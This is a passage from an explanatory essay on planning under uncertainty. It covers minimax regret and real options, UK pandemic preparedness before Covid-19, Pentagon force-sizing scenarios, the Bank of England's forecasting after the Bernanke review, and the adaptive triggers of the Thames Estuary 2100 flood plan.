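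National Grid, which ran Britain's electricity system, used minimax regret in 2015 to recommend how much generating capacity the country should secure for the winter of 2019–20. From 5 main scenarios and 14 variations, it arrived at 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary found that two extreme variations together produced the same figure without the other 17 cases. Those 17 could have changed considerably without affecting the recommendation, so an organization can analyze many scenarios with this method and still plan on only two.

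National Grid said the method worked without probabilities as long as the scenarios covered "a range of credible outcomes". Wheatcroft and colleagues reply that anyone who leaves out a scenario because it is too unlikely has already made a judgment about probability. This is a strong objection, given how much depends on the most extreme scenario planners keep. As a compromise, Anderson and Zachary suggest that planners state only that an extreme scenario is less likely than the main scenario it came from.

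Minimax regret is also open to manipulation. Suppose a contractor who wants to build the larger factory proposes a joint venture that would earn $1,500 if demand is 200, break even if it is 100 and lose $700 if it is 50. The company would reject the venture because the venture's largest regret is $1,000. But the proposal raises the best possible result for a demand of 200, which raises the largest regret for the factory of 100 from $600 to $900. This breaks the tie in favor of the factory of 200, although neither factory has changed.

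### Losses without a price, and the cost of hedging

Toplu-Tutay and colleagues measured interrupted medical care separately from financial loss, giving more weight to long closures, large buildings and socially vulnerable neighborhoods. They then calculated how much money it would cost to reduce the disruption, so officials can choose how far to reduce it without agreeing on what a day of hospital care is worth. With a budget of $600 million, planners could halve the disruption while raising the expected financial loss by only 0.002%. With $300 million, a 20% reduction raised the loss by 4.6%.

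Planners can also use the readiness rule in reverse, starting with a year and finding the cost ratios that would justify it. Being ready in year 8 makes sense for the bus company only if a late year costs between about 0.8 and 1.9 times as much as an early one. Year 4 is best for any ratio between about 6 and 19. A health agency that can't put a price on deaths may still be sure that a late year is at least six times as bad as an early one, which would be enough to rule out the median.

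Preparing for other cases also costs money that usually turns out to be unnecessary. In one example from Dong and colleagues, five data centers each had an 80% chance of being built and two each had a 10% chance. Grid spending was $18.5 million a year under the weighted plan, compared with $3.3 million under a plan that ignored the two unlikely centers. There was an 81% chance that developers would build neither, so the additional $15 million a year would achieve nothing. But if one of the two went ahead, the cheaper plan could leave customers short of power worth $1.2 billion in a year.

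The same arithmetic can show that flexibility is too expensive. Suppose the company builds a factory of 100 at $4 a unit and can pay for the right to add another 100 units at the same price once it knows the demand. It has a 20% chance of using this right and would then earn another $600, so the right is worth at most $120. If the landowner charges $30 a year to keep the neighboring plot free and the company expects to wait five years, the right would cost $150, so the company should let the plot go.

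## Government planning: pandemics, defense and economic forecasts

When the harm from being unprepared would far exceed the burden of preparing, it makes sense to plan for a bad case rather than the median. For years before Covid-19, British health officials planned for a pandemic that would kill about 750,000 people, more than three times as many as the 1918 influenza pandemic killed in Britain. They were still badly unprepared in 2020 because they had planned for influenza.

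### One influenza scenario

The *Module 1 report* of the UK's official Covid-19 inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Hallett, 2024). The report's evidence shows how a long list of risks shrank to a single scenario.

The government's risk assessments covered many kinds of emergency. For each one, officials normally wrote a single "reasonable worst-case scenario", a version of the event that was severe but still plausible. Infectious diseases had two, and the expected deaths were very different:

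| Edition | Pandemic influenza | Other emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Officials based the second scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. The expert committee that advised them had said another such outbreak was likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact beyond that. The table therefore had no entry for a non-influenza disease that might kill hundreds of thousands of people, and nobody had to plan for one.

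In 2011 the health department published a strategy for an influenza pandemic, which it meant to be adaptable to other diseases. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland adopted it, and it remained the UK's only pandemic strategy until Covid-19.

Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu, had warned that people might read a reasonable worst case as a prediction. A briefing note for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, gave 750,000 deaths as the reasonable worst case for a pandemic. It put the chance of a pandemic at 3% in any year, because there had been three in the 20th century. The 3% covered pandemics of every severity, but a busy minister could easily have taken it as the chance of 750,000 deaths.

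The 2011 planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those would die. With the UK's 2020 population of about 67 million, that comes to 837,500 deaths. They thought containing a new virus, either abroad or on arrival, would almost certainly be impossible, and they doubted that local restrictions would gain time. Healthy people would carry on with normal life as far as possible, and the government would rely on voluntary compliance with its advice. The planners aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks.

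Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal in October 2016, used similar assumptions. The organizers set it in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, when the virus had spread widely and the vaccine had not yet arrived. More than 900 people practiced dealing with overwhelmed hospitals and care services, but did not practice keeping the virus out or slowing its spread. The exercise still exposed serious weaknesses in the plan for influenza, and the organizers concluded that the UK could not cope with a severe pandemic.

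Earlier that year, officials had held a smaller exercise called Alice about an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. They discussed quarantine and contact tracing. Nobody revised the 2011 strategy after either exercise.

Officials also assumed in one scenario that basic contact tracing would stop a disease like SARS while the outbreak was small, and in the other that nothing would stop influenza. As a result, nobody planned to trace contacts during an outbreak as large as an influenza pandemic. In early 2020 the UK had no system that it could quickly expand for testing, tracing and isolating people, and no plans for border screening or quarantine on a large scale. It had no guidelines on when to impose a lockdown, and the Treasury had not planned for one.

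Between 2008 and 2019, the risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS, but the government could not produce one when Hallett asked for it. She received only an interim plan that a health agency had written in 2003 and an internal document about MERS from 2014. She was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

Of the five checks used here, British pandemic planning passes the one on Numbers only on a generous reading, since just one of the two sets of figures described a pandemic. It fails on Triggers because the strategy's table of mild, moderate and severe outbreaks described what to expect but not who should do what. It also fails on Revision, because officials noted in November 2018 and again a year later that the strategy needed a "refresh", but had only minor changes in mind.

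The result for Reserves depends on whether the government's stockpiles are compared with the needs of a normal year or with those of a pandemic other than influenza. The government held antiviral drugs and protective equipment that it would not have needed in a normal year. These were a real reserve against an influenza pandemic but much less of one against a pandemic of another disease, although masks and gloves were useful for both.

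### Whether influenza was a reasonable choice

Hallett agrees that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk. Experts across the Western world gave the same advice, so it was reasonable to put influenza first. She objects that officials left out every other pandemic risk of that size, even though a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the office responsible for the risk assessments from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that her office "did not realistically have the capacity" for multiple pandemic scenarios. She thought it was better to identify useful capabilities and adapt them quickly in an emergency.

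A rough calculation shows the limits of this defense. Hallett cites an estimate that the government's spending on Covid-19 will exceed £376 billion. Suppose better preparation would have saved 1% of this, and a pandemic this expensive has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The preparation would then be worth about £38 million a year, not counting lives saved. That would easily pay for a few more analysts and scenarios, but not for a large testing system that goes unused between pandemics.

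Hancock argued that the mistake of choosing influenza did much less damage than the "flawed doctrine" of dealing with a pandemic's effects instead of preventing them. He had an interest in saying so, since he had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months before the pandemic. But he has a point, because a coronavirus scenario would have achieved little if officials had assumed that virus was unstoppable too.

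But the two mistakes are hard to separate. Influenza usually passes between people faster than the original strain of Covid-19 did, which leaves less time to trace contacts. Influenza drugs also existed, and manufacturers knew how to make influenza vaccines. Assuming that containment would fail was therefore more reasonable for influenza than for a coronavirus. A second pandemic scenario would have given officials a reason to ask whether that assumption held for every disease.

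Poor execution also played a part. Health and care services were already near or over capacity, and departments had put off pandemic work to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. When Covid-19 arrived, ministers abandoned the 2011 strategy instead of adapting it. Nobody can know how well it would have worked if the government had carried it out properly.

The government has since changed its scenarios, and its 2022 risk assessment included more general ones for pandemics and emerging diseases. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* lists Hallett's 2024 recommendations, including a wider range of scenarios for each risk, a new emergency strategy that governments reassess at least every three years, and a national pandemic exercise at least as often. The UK government replied in January 2025 and has sent two updates since, most recently in January 2026. In the autumn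 of 2025 it held a large national exercise, Pegasus, based on an enterovirus instead of influenza.

The inquiry published its second report in November 2025. Its first lesson for future emergencies, reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), is to plan for multiple scenarios before and during an emergency. The UK government (2026) published its response in March.

Several officials and scientists drew a different lesson. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that it was impossible to have a specific response ready for every eventuality, and stressed general capabilities that would help in many of them. This is sensible, but planners still need scenarios. To decide how many tests a day the country's laboratories should be able to process, they have to imagine at least one disease that spreads at a particular speed,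 and preferably several. The government would clearly pass the Decisions check if it paid for capacity that it would not have bought for influenza alone.

### How the Pentagon sizes its forces

A defense department needs scenarios to decide even how many aircraft to own. After the Cold War, the US Department of Defense planned for nearly simultaneous wars against Iraq and North Korea. In a 1993 review, it estimated that one such war would require 10 wings of Air Force fighters, and decided to keep 20. It also calculated that 10 aircraft carriers would be enough for both wars, but kept 12 because the Navy wanted some stationed overseas in peacetime. The two wars determined much of the force, but the services could still get more by citing other needs.

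In *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (2019), a study for the U.S. Army War College, Michael Fitzsimmons describes how the department tried to plan for more than these two wars. He worked on its later scenarios, both on its staff and as a consultant. Until 2002 each service generally used its own scenarios and assumptions. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that this had frustrated Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary. According to GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019), he had no objective way to choose between, say, more ships for the Navy and more fighters for the Air Force.

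The department therefore set up a joint process, later called Support for Strategic Analysis. It was supposed to give every service the same scenarios and to cover a wider range of conflicts. For each threat, three offices added increasing amounts of detail:

1. The policy office described the enemy, the American objectives and the main assumptions.
2. The Joint Staff, which works for the country's most senior military officer, wrote a plan for fighting the war and listed the main forces it would need, such as ships and fighter squadrons.
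3. The office for cost and program analysis estimated the exact number and type of units.

The services then put this information into their own models of the war, worked out what forces they needed and used the results to support their budgets.

Officially, the forces listed in a scenario were a starting point for analysis, not a requirement. In practice, a service whose ships were on the list had a good chance of showing later that it needed them, which is why people argued so hard about the assumptions. Officials told GAO that the services had used their part in the process to get their favored forces onto the list, and that the services' own analyses then stayed close to it. Fitzsimmons writes that the starting points too often became the ending points because nobody spent enough time on the analysis that was supposed to follow.

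The need for agreement also made the scenarios more conventional. If the Army and the Marines both wanted a mission, the planners could give part of it to each. If drone swarms looked like the best way to attack a target, the planners had to choose another method, because current doctrine did not cover swarms. Some convenient assumptions also went untested. For example, all four services tended to assume that their forces would be highly ready for a war, while reporting problems that would take four years or more to fix.

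The people running the process tried several times to broaden the set of scenarios, adding smaller conflicts, counterterrorism and work with foreign armies. By 2010 they had dozens of scenarios and had combined some into three alternative futures, each covering about ten years of overlapping operations. That year's defense review used these futures to set its rules for the size of the force. This improved on the 2006 review, which GAO found had not comprehensively assessed different ways to organize and size the forces.

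The new scenarios soon had a good test in 2011, when the Defense Department had to find more than $400 billion in savings over ten years and its leaders needed to know which missions they could still afford. The Joint Staff and the cost office had both helped create the scenarios, but each based its analysis on existing war plans and data from current operations instead. All references to the scenarios were cut in the final edit of the planning guidance issued by Leon Panetta, the new defense secretary. The deliberations ended with a tabletop war game that used scenarios from several sources. Fitzsimmons asks how much the official scenarios influenced the resulting strategy and budget, and answers "not much."

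He gives several reasons. Defense secretaries dealt with current operations all the time but saw the scenarios only a few times a year. Some senior officials thought the scenarios were unrealistic, or compromises the bureaucracy had made to keep everyone happy. The alternative futures were also too complicated for a meeting of two dozen people.

After that, the process broke down. The cost office stopped producing its detailed versions because each could take up to two years. The Joint Staff stopped writing new war plans for the scenarios in 2015 and retired the old ones in 2018. In guidance from 2016, the department's leaders acknowledged that wars and budget cuts, rather than the scenario process, had caused the large shifts in spending since the Cold War.

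On this evidence, the department far exceeded the requirements of the Numbers check but mostly failed the Decisions check. GAO reports one exception. The Air Force tested how different rates of buying F-35 fighters would affect its risk, and found that it could lower the risk by keeping purchases steady instead of increasing them and spending the savings on munitions.

### Why more scenarios were not enough

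The department accepted GAO's recommendations but disputed some of its criticism. It argued that the process had been poorly managed but was not fundamentally unsound, and that the services routinely tested assumptions for their own use.

Fitzsimmons thinks the design was flawed because the department tried to serve two groups with the same scenarios. Leaders choosing a strategy need many rough scenarios that they can change during a discussion, while officials choosing the features of a new missile need a few very detailed ones. He recommends separating the two tasks. The design flaw explains more than poor management does, since the scenarios were fairly useful for individual programs and much less so for strategy. However, he took part in the events he describes, and GAO relied heavily on interviews with officials from competing offices.

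A broad set of scenarios can also make it harder for leaders to refuse requests. Fitzsimmons takes this argument from Arnold Kanter, who studied defense budgets of the 1950s and 1960s. President Eisenhower's strategy relied mainly on nuclear weapons, so his defense secretaries could reject a larger conventional force on principle. President Kennedy wanted to be able to respond to a wide range of Soviet challenges. Every service could say that its favorite program provided more options, and the defense secretary had to argue against each program separately.

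This is a serious argument for a narrow baseline, but it applies mostly when the services use scenarios to justify additions. If the total budget is fixed, a service that wants to prepare for another kind of war has to say what it would give up. In 2011 the department had a fixed budget and a broad set of scenarios, but its leaders didn't use the two together.

According to GAO's follow-up, the department set up a group in 2021 to oversee analysis, and in February 2022 the deputy secretary issued standards for studies that support major decisions. Analysts must include at least one case based on the common starting point, and the department expects them to add others that differ from it. They must also offer leaders several options and show which assumptions matter most. GAO then marked all three of its recommendations as implemented, based on the standards, the group and some updated scenarios.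 This is not evidence that any service has changed its forces as a result.

### The Bank of England's central forecast

A central bank has better reasons than most organizations to keep a single baseline. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has nine members but sets one interest rate. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, notes that central banks use forecasts both to make decisions and to manage what financial markets expect. One published forecast is easier for markets to understand than four. The committee can also revise its decision at the next meeting, usually six or seven weeks later, while a navy that orders the wrong ship may have to keep using it for decades.

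The Bank traditionally published its most likely path for inflation, surrounded by shaded bands showing the range of other possible outcomes. This is called a fan chart because the bands widen further into the future. The Bank could make them wider on one side, for example if it thought inflation was more likely to be surprisingly high than surprisingly low.

In that case, the most likely value is no longer the average. The Bank drew its charts from a distribution made of two halves of different bell curves, joined at the mode. If the lower half has a standard deviation of σ₁ and the upper half σ₂, then

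mean = mode + √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁)

Suppose the central forecast is 2%, σ₁ is 1 percentage point and σ₂ is 1.5. The mean is then 2.4%, the median is about 2.3%, and inflation has a 60% chance of being above the central forecast.

This matters because of a result that Herbert Simon proved in 1956. If the economy responds linearly to interest rates, and the harm from missing the inflation target grows with the square of the miss, then the best policy is the same as if the mean forecast were certain. Under these conditions, a committee loses nothing by planning on one number, as long as that number is the mean. A committee that used the 2% in the example would set its interest rate too low. The Bank also published the mean, but its main forecast was the mode.

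Simon's result also fails when the committee has misunderstood how the economy works, which was closer to the problem in 2021. That November, the Bank expected inflation to peak at about 5% the following spring. It reached 11.1% in October 2022. Much of the difference came from energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, which few forecasters had expected. But Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* also points to the Bank's early assumption that the rise in inflation would be temporary. The Bank was probably too confident that people would keep expecting low inflation.

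### What Bernanke recommended

In July 2023 the Bank of England announced that Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, would review its forecasting (Bank of England, 2024). He published 12 recommendations in April 2024.

Bernanke found that the Bank of England's main economic model had "significant shortcomings" and that its forecasting system was unwieldy. According to Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?*, the forecast mixed the staff's projections with the committee's views, and possibly no one believed the result. MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* quotes him as saying that the fan charts had "weak conceptual foundations", received little public attention and should be eliminated.

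Another problem was that the central forecast assumed interest rates would follow the path investors expected, so the Bank was publishing a baseline that it might not have believed. Suppose investors expect rates to fall to 3%, and the Bank forecasts on that basis that inflation will still be 2.5% in two years, above its target of 2%. Readers have to work out that the committee probably thinks 3% is too low.

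Bernanke wanted the Bank of England to give its central forecast less emphasis without abandoning it. Climate Econometrics' *The Bernanke Review Overview and Data* quotes his recommendation to regularly "augment" the forecast with alternative scenarios, which would show the public what the committee was worried about and how it might respond. The Bank accepted all 12 recommendations.

*The Bernanke Review*, by Aikman and Barwell, collects responses from people who follow the Bank closely, including some economists who were less enthusiastic. Robert Wood of Pantheon Macroeconomics called Bernanke's review a huge missed opportunity. Tomasz Wieladek of the investment firm T. Rowe Price warned that scenario-based guidance on interest rates might raise UK risk premia, the extra return investors demand for holding risky assets. This could happen if investors were left guessing which scenario the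 committee believed.

### Whether the Bank's scenarios have changed a decision

By November 2024 the committee was discussing three cases for how long high inflation would persist. In the first, it would fade largely by itself. In the second, bringing it down would require a period of weak economic activity. In the third, companies and workers had changed how they set prices and wages, so inflation would be harder to bring down. The three cases varied along one dimension, and the Bank based its central projection on the middle one, as Wack expected managers to do.

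In May 2025 the Bank of England published a central projection with two alternatives. In one, uncertainty made households and companies spend less, and inflation was lower. In the other, inflation was more persistent. Since November 2025 it has also published a short statement from each member of its Monetary Policy Committee explaining their vote. Outsiders can now see much more clearly than before 2024 which risks each member takes seriously.

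It is harder to show that a scenario changed an interest rate. At the May 2025 meeting, five members voted to cut the rate by a quarter of a percentage point, two wanted a half-point cut and two wanted no change. The two scenarios could explain the disagreement, since one supported lower rates and the other higher ones. But committee members often disagreed before the Bank published scenarios, and someone who looked only at the central projection might also have voted for a quarter-point cut.

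Clare Lombardelli, a deputy governor, comes closer to passing the Decisions check. In a speech in November 2024, she judged the risks of higher and lower inflation to be about equally likely, but she was more worried about higher inflation because correcting it might do more economic harm. A single forecast can't support this kind of argument. To pass the check fully, she also needed to say how she would have voted without the other cases.

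The Bank does not usually commit to triggers, and its experience with something similar was discouraging. In August 2013 it said it would not consider raising its rate until unemployment had fallen to 7%, which it expected to take about three years. Within six months unemployment was down to 7.1%, and the Bank replaced the guidance without raising the rate.

### Three ways to arrive at a favored case

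None of the three favored cases was clearly a median. In pandemic planning, officials chose influenza, which was familiar because it had caused all three pandemics they counted in the 20th century. They planned for a severity close to the worst they considered plausible.

The Pentagon's two wars were also familiar, since the US had recently fought Iraq and had kept troops in South Korea for decades. After 2002, bargaining had more influence on the details, because each service helped write the scenarios that would justify the forces it wanted to protect. The Bank of England chose the most likely path, although its forecast was partly a compromise between the staff and the committee.

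| Check | UK pandemic planning before 2020 | Pentagon, 2002–2018 | Bank of England, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Weak pass | Pass | Pass |
| Decisions | Fail for pandemics other than influenza | Mostly fail | Unclear |
| Reserves | Mainly for influenza | Partial: a force sized for two wars has spare capacity in one | Little need, since it can soon change the rate |
| Triggers | Fail | None reported | None, by choice |
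| Revision | Fail | Fail by 2018, when many scenarios were out of date | Pass |

These problems call for different remedies. British officials needed someone to ask what would happen if the next pandemic were not influenza, and experts from countries that had dealt with SARS or MERS could have done that. More expert advice would have helped the Pentagon less, because the services already knew about the alternatives and had reasons to avoid them. Someone with no forces to protect had to choose which assumptions the services would test and require them to do it. The Bank can partly correct its problem by giving the mean as much attention as the mode when the risks are lopsided.

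## Keeping other futures in the plan: options, reserves and triggers

An organization can give every department the same baseline and still prepare for other futures, provided the preparations have their own money, dates and people. Methods from defense planning, finance, computer modeling and flood management fit together into one procedure:

1. Find the assumptions on which the plan depends.
2. Sort the possible actions into those that help in every scenario and those that help in only some.
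3. Carry out the first group and buy cheap options on the second.
4. Give each option a trigger, with an owner and a prepared action.
5. Review all of this on a set date, and not only after a shock.

### Finding the assumptions

The first step uses assumption-based planning, which RAND developed mainly for the US Army. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making. The method therefore starts from an existing plan. Planners list its assumptions and pick out those that are both "load-bearing" and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force the organization to change the plan substantially, and vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail while the plan is in force.

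The ferry company's baseline assumes that fuel will stay at today's price. That could easily turn out wrong, but the company could raise its fares, so the assumption is vulnerable but not load-bearing. A more dangerous assumption is that the crews will stay until the last sailing. Deckhands who know their jobs will end when the bridge opens have good reason to leave a year early, and the boats can't sail without them. All three scenarios assume the crews will stay, so the managers wouldn't find this problem by comparing them.

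For each such assumption, planners choose a signpost, meaning an event or measurement that would show the assumption weakening. The ferry company might watch for more than one deckhand in ten resigning within a year. Planners also look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, such as a bonus for anyone who stays to the end. Hedging actions, such as an agreement with a mainland crewing agency, prepare for the assumption's failure.

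British pandemic planning before 2020 might have benefited from this exercise. Without writing a second pandemic scenario, an official could have questioned the assumption that nobody could contain a new virus. But someone has to notice the assumption first, and the people who wrote the plan are badly placed to do so. Dewar (2009), in *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, gives the method a fairly narrow role, as a way to test and improve finished plans.

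### Sorting the actions

With three scenarios and a dozen possible actions, managers can sort the actions in a table. If many quantities are uncertain, they may need robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND. Analysts build a computer model of how a plan would turn out and run it with hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They search the results for conditions common to the failures, change the plan to deal with them and run the model again. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes using the method to find a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies for cutting emissions.

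If the ferry company did this for its new boat, it would find losses if the bridge opens by year four, and also if the bridge opens in year five or six and the boat sells for only $2 million instead of the expected $6 million. The managers can't do much about the bridge, but they could look for a buyer who will guarantee a resale price. Minimax regret would have drawn their attention to the single worst case, whereas this search shows them which combinations of conditions lead to losses. The search can only vary what the analysts put into the model, though, so if they leave out crews, it won't show the risk of resignations.

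Alchemy, the chemical producer that tested its Asian supply chain strategy against four scenarios, sorted its initiatives without such a model. By mid-2014, it was advancing those that suited most of the scenarios and suspending those that suited only one. The project covered 13 countries and involved the supply chain heads of 18 business units, along with other managers. The planners interviewed global and regional leaders and examined more than 200 documents to write the scenarios.

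Schoemaker and Phadnis present this as a success, and say the exercise also alerted managers to subtle changes such as economic slowdowns in China. If managers had learned by 2014 that a scenario had become unlikely, they were right to stop spending on it. But they may instead have suspended an initiative because it looked unprofitable under the baseline, in which case the company was drifting back to planning for one future. A list of suspended initiatives would look the same either way, and Schoemaker and Phadnis don't give the reasons for individual suspensions.

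Counting the scenarios in which an initiative works is also a poor way to value it. Suppose two initiatives cost $1 million each. The first brings in $2 million in three of the four scenarios, which together have a 90% chance, so it is worth $0.8 million on average after its cost. The second saves $20 million in the fourth scenario, which has a 10% chance, and does nothing in the rest, so it is worth more, at $1 million on average after its cost.

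How much a company loses by suspending an initiative depends on how quickly it could restart. A company that stops work on a second warehouse but keeps the lease and the drawings still has most of the option. It loses the option once it gives up the lease and the project team finds other jobs, even if the status report still lists the project as suspended. The published evidence shows that Alchemy adapted well to the futures it thought likely, but not how much protection it kept against the others.

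### Buying options

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make or change an investment later. The organization pays a small amount now, waits until an important uncertainty is resolved, and then decides whether to go ahead.

Suppose a court will rule within a year on a challenge to the bridge. The ferry company gives the opponents a 30% chance of winning, which would delay the bridge to year twelve. Otherwise it will open in year four. The shipyard is nearly full, but it offers to hold a building slot and today's $10 million price for one year, for a fee. Using the same earnings and 8% discount rate as in the earlier appraisal of the boat, the choices have these values in millions of dollars:

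| Choice | Bridge in year 4 (70%) | Bridge in year 12 (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | −1.0 | +9.6 | +2.2 |
| Charter only | +0.8 | +2.9 | +1.4 |
| Hold the slot, then decide | +0.8 | +8.4 | +3.1 |

Waiting costs the company $1.2 million if the bridge is late, because the new boat arrives a year later and the company has to charter one for that year. But waiting saves it from owning a boat it doesn't need. The slot is therefore worth a fee of up to about $0.9 million. It would be worth nothing if the company intended to buy the boat whatever the court decided, or if the ruling came after the slot expired.

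Other options need no special contract. Schoemaker and Phadnis suggest building a plant in stages, arranging in advance to sell off spare capacity, or adding shifts if demand is high. They acknowledge that some investments, such as a semiconductor factory costing more than $10 billion, can't be divided. In those cases, scenarios can help managers judge the risk but not avoid it.

### Setting triggers and review dates

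An option is of little use if nobody notices when to exercise it. Planners who use adaptive pathways, a method best known from the work of Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues in the Netherlands, address this by planning a sequence of actions. Each action works until conditions reach a certain threshold, after which the organization has to switch to another. Planners draw the possible sequences like a subway map, with transfer points where one action can give way to the next.

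The organization must decide well before the indicator reaches the threshold. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008), a conference paper about the Thames, explains how to find the date of that decision, called the decision point. Planners monitor the indicator, use its rate of change to predict when it will reach the threshold, and subtract the lead time, which is how long the work takes to plan and build.

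This date is very sensitive to the rate of change. Suppose a flood wall can cope with another 40 centimeters of sea level rise, and raising it takes 30 years from decision to completion. If the sea rises by 4 millimeters a year, it will reach the limit in 100 years, and the city has 70 years to decide. If the sea rises two and a half times as fast, by 10 millimeters a year, it will reach the limit in 40 years, and the city has only 10 years to decide, a seventh as long.

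A review on a fixed date lets planners catch slow changes that never set off a trigger and check whether they are still watching the right things. Schoemaker and Phadnis note that the most valuable signals may be those that fit none of the scenarios, because they suggest that the scenarios need revision. Shell and the Pentagon were among the many organizations that failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989. Planners who hold a review only after a shock are likely to concentrate on preventing a repeat of that shock.

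### The Thames Estuary plan

London's flood defenses are a well-documented example of a plan with real triggers. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, protects the city from North Sea storm tides. The government built it in response to a flood in 1953, and it opened in 1984. Work on the plan began in 2003. According to a case study by the German development agency GIZ (2024), a major change to the defenses takes 20 to 30 years, so the planners couldn't wait until they knew how fast the sea would rise.

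The river walls upstream of the barrier are high enough only for ordinary high tides. The Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, closes the gates when it expects a tide to overtop the walls. Closures will become more frequent as the sea rises, leaving less time for maintenance. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years, gives a limit of 50 closures a year on average. The agency can stay below this limit by having the walls raised, which lets higher tides pass through the open gates.

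The planners fixed the heights that the walls must reach and left the dates adjustable. The agency reviews ten indicators every five years and updates the whole plan at least every ten. These are the thresholds that matter most:

| Indicator | Threshold | Prepared action |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier closures | 50 a year on average | Raise the upstream walls |
| Height of storm tides | Barrier no longer protects against a 1-in-1,000-year storm tide | Upgrade or replace the barrier |
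| Accuracy of tide forecasts | Within 0.2 meters for every high tide by 2040 | If missed, raise the upstream walls sooner |
| Condition of walls and banks | 98% at or above the required grade | Repair the worst first |

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) reported that sea level had recently been rising about 4.5 millimeters a year, slightly faster than the plan projected. The agency thought a much faster rate was unlikely and saw little need to hurry. After new national climate projections appeared in 2018, it chose to base its deadlines on the highest of them, a rise of 1.15 meters between 1990 and 2100, and to test the plan against others. It judged that a city with so much to lose should plan for a high outcome, though it did not consider this one the most likely.

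The agency also worked with the University of Southampton on a computer model of future closures. Brand and Haigh explain in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* that the model simulates many possible combinations of sea level, tides, storms and river flow. Partly because of its results, the agency moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050. It acted because it expected to reach the threshold, although there had been no statistically significant increase in closures at the time.

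The 2023 update also widened the options for the barrier itself. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the original plan favored two options, but a new economic review found that the costs and benefits of the alternatives were much closer together. The agency now keeps seven options open and has moved the date for choosing one from 2050 to 2040. Three of the seven, which include locks and a second set of gates, are too expensive to justify now, although the agency expects to need such a barrier by 2120.

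Keeping a site available is a real option in the financial sense, and the Environment Agency has only begun to acquire it. The agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* says that officials will need rights to the land for every option until they choose one. In December 2025 the agency published maps of two areas of interest, covering 4 and 7 square kilometers. A plan for securing the land is due by 2030, and until then a developer could still build on the best site.

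The plan did cross one threshold. By 2021, only 97.5% of the walls and banks met their required condition, down from 98.6% five years earlier. The shortfall was small, about 15 structures out of more than 3,000. The agency gave priority to repairing its own substandard defenses, but it maintains just 12% of all the defenses. In London, an 1879 law lets it do the work and charge the owner, but elsewhere it has no express power to make owners carry out repairs.

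A much larger problem emerged in August 2026. The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 instead of 2070. The officials expected 50 closures a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take up to 30 years to build.

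If a new barrier does take 30 years, a decision in 2040 is just in time for 2070. For a barrier in 2060, the government would have to decide by 2030, and for one in 2050 it should have decided in 2020. With a 20-year lead time, the deadlines for those two barriers would be 2040 and 2030. The agency had derived the 2070 date from the height of storm tides, but the officials were worried about how often the gates were closing. The number of closures may therefore reach its threshold well before storm tides reach the height the agency used to schedule its largest decision.

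### How triggers fail

Some indicators change too late to be useful. Between 1982 and 2020, the Thames Barrier closed more than ten times in only three of its operating years, but in one, 2013–14, it closed 50 times. If the agency had treated a single bad year as a trigger, it would have raised a false alarm. An average avoids this problem but may take many years to show a lasting increase. Projections give earlier warning, though they can be wrong. Schoemaker and Phadnis give the example of measuring rainfall high on a mountain to predict flooding in the valley.

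People also explain signals away. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a submarine captain who heard muffled explosions from the shore on December 7, 1941, and assumed that workers were blasting a new road from Pearl Harbor. A threshold written in advance helps because it leaves less room for interpretation, but managers can still change the threshold when they reach it. The Bank of England did something similar in 2014 when it replaced its unemployment guidance.

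Changing a threshold is sometimes justified. If engineers found a faster way to service the gates, the Environment Agency could reasonably allow 60 closures a year instead of 50. The same change would be harder to justify if the only new facts were that closures had reached 50 and the walls weren't ready. One safeguard is to record the reasons for a threshold's value, so that anyone who wants to change it has to show which reason no longer holds.

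An organization may also count an action as prepared when it isn't ready. To close the barrier less often, the agency intends to stop using it against smaller river floods in west London from 2035. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* promises alternative arrangements for the affected communities by then, so the action has a responsible agency and a deadline. But in October 2026, the Environment Agency's *West London Communities project* still described the work as an early-stage study, and the agency had postponed public consultation from August to the autumn. It had received its consultants' flood modeling in March 2025 and was slow to publish it.

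Nine years may be enough to find a solution. If it isn't, officials in 2035 will have to choose between leaving some homes at higher risk of flooding and continuing to wear out the barrier. A lack of money could cause similar trouble for the rest of the plan, because an owner with a deadline but no budget can do little when a trigger is reached. The IET, a British engineering institution, put the plan's cost at £16 billion and reported a funding gap.

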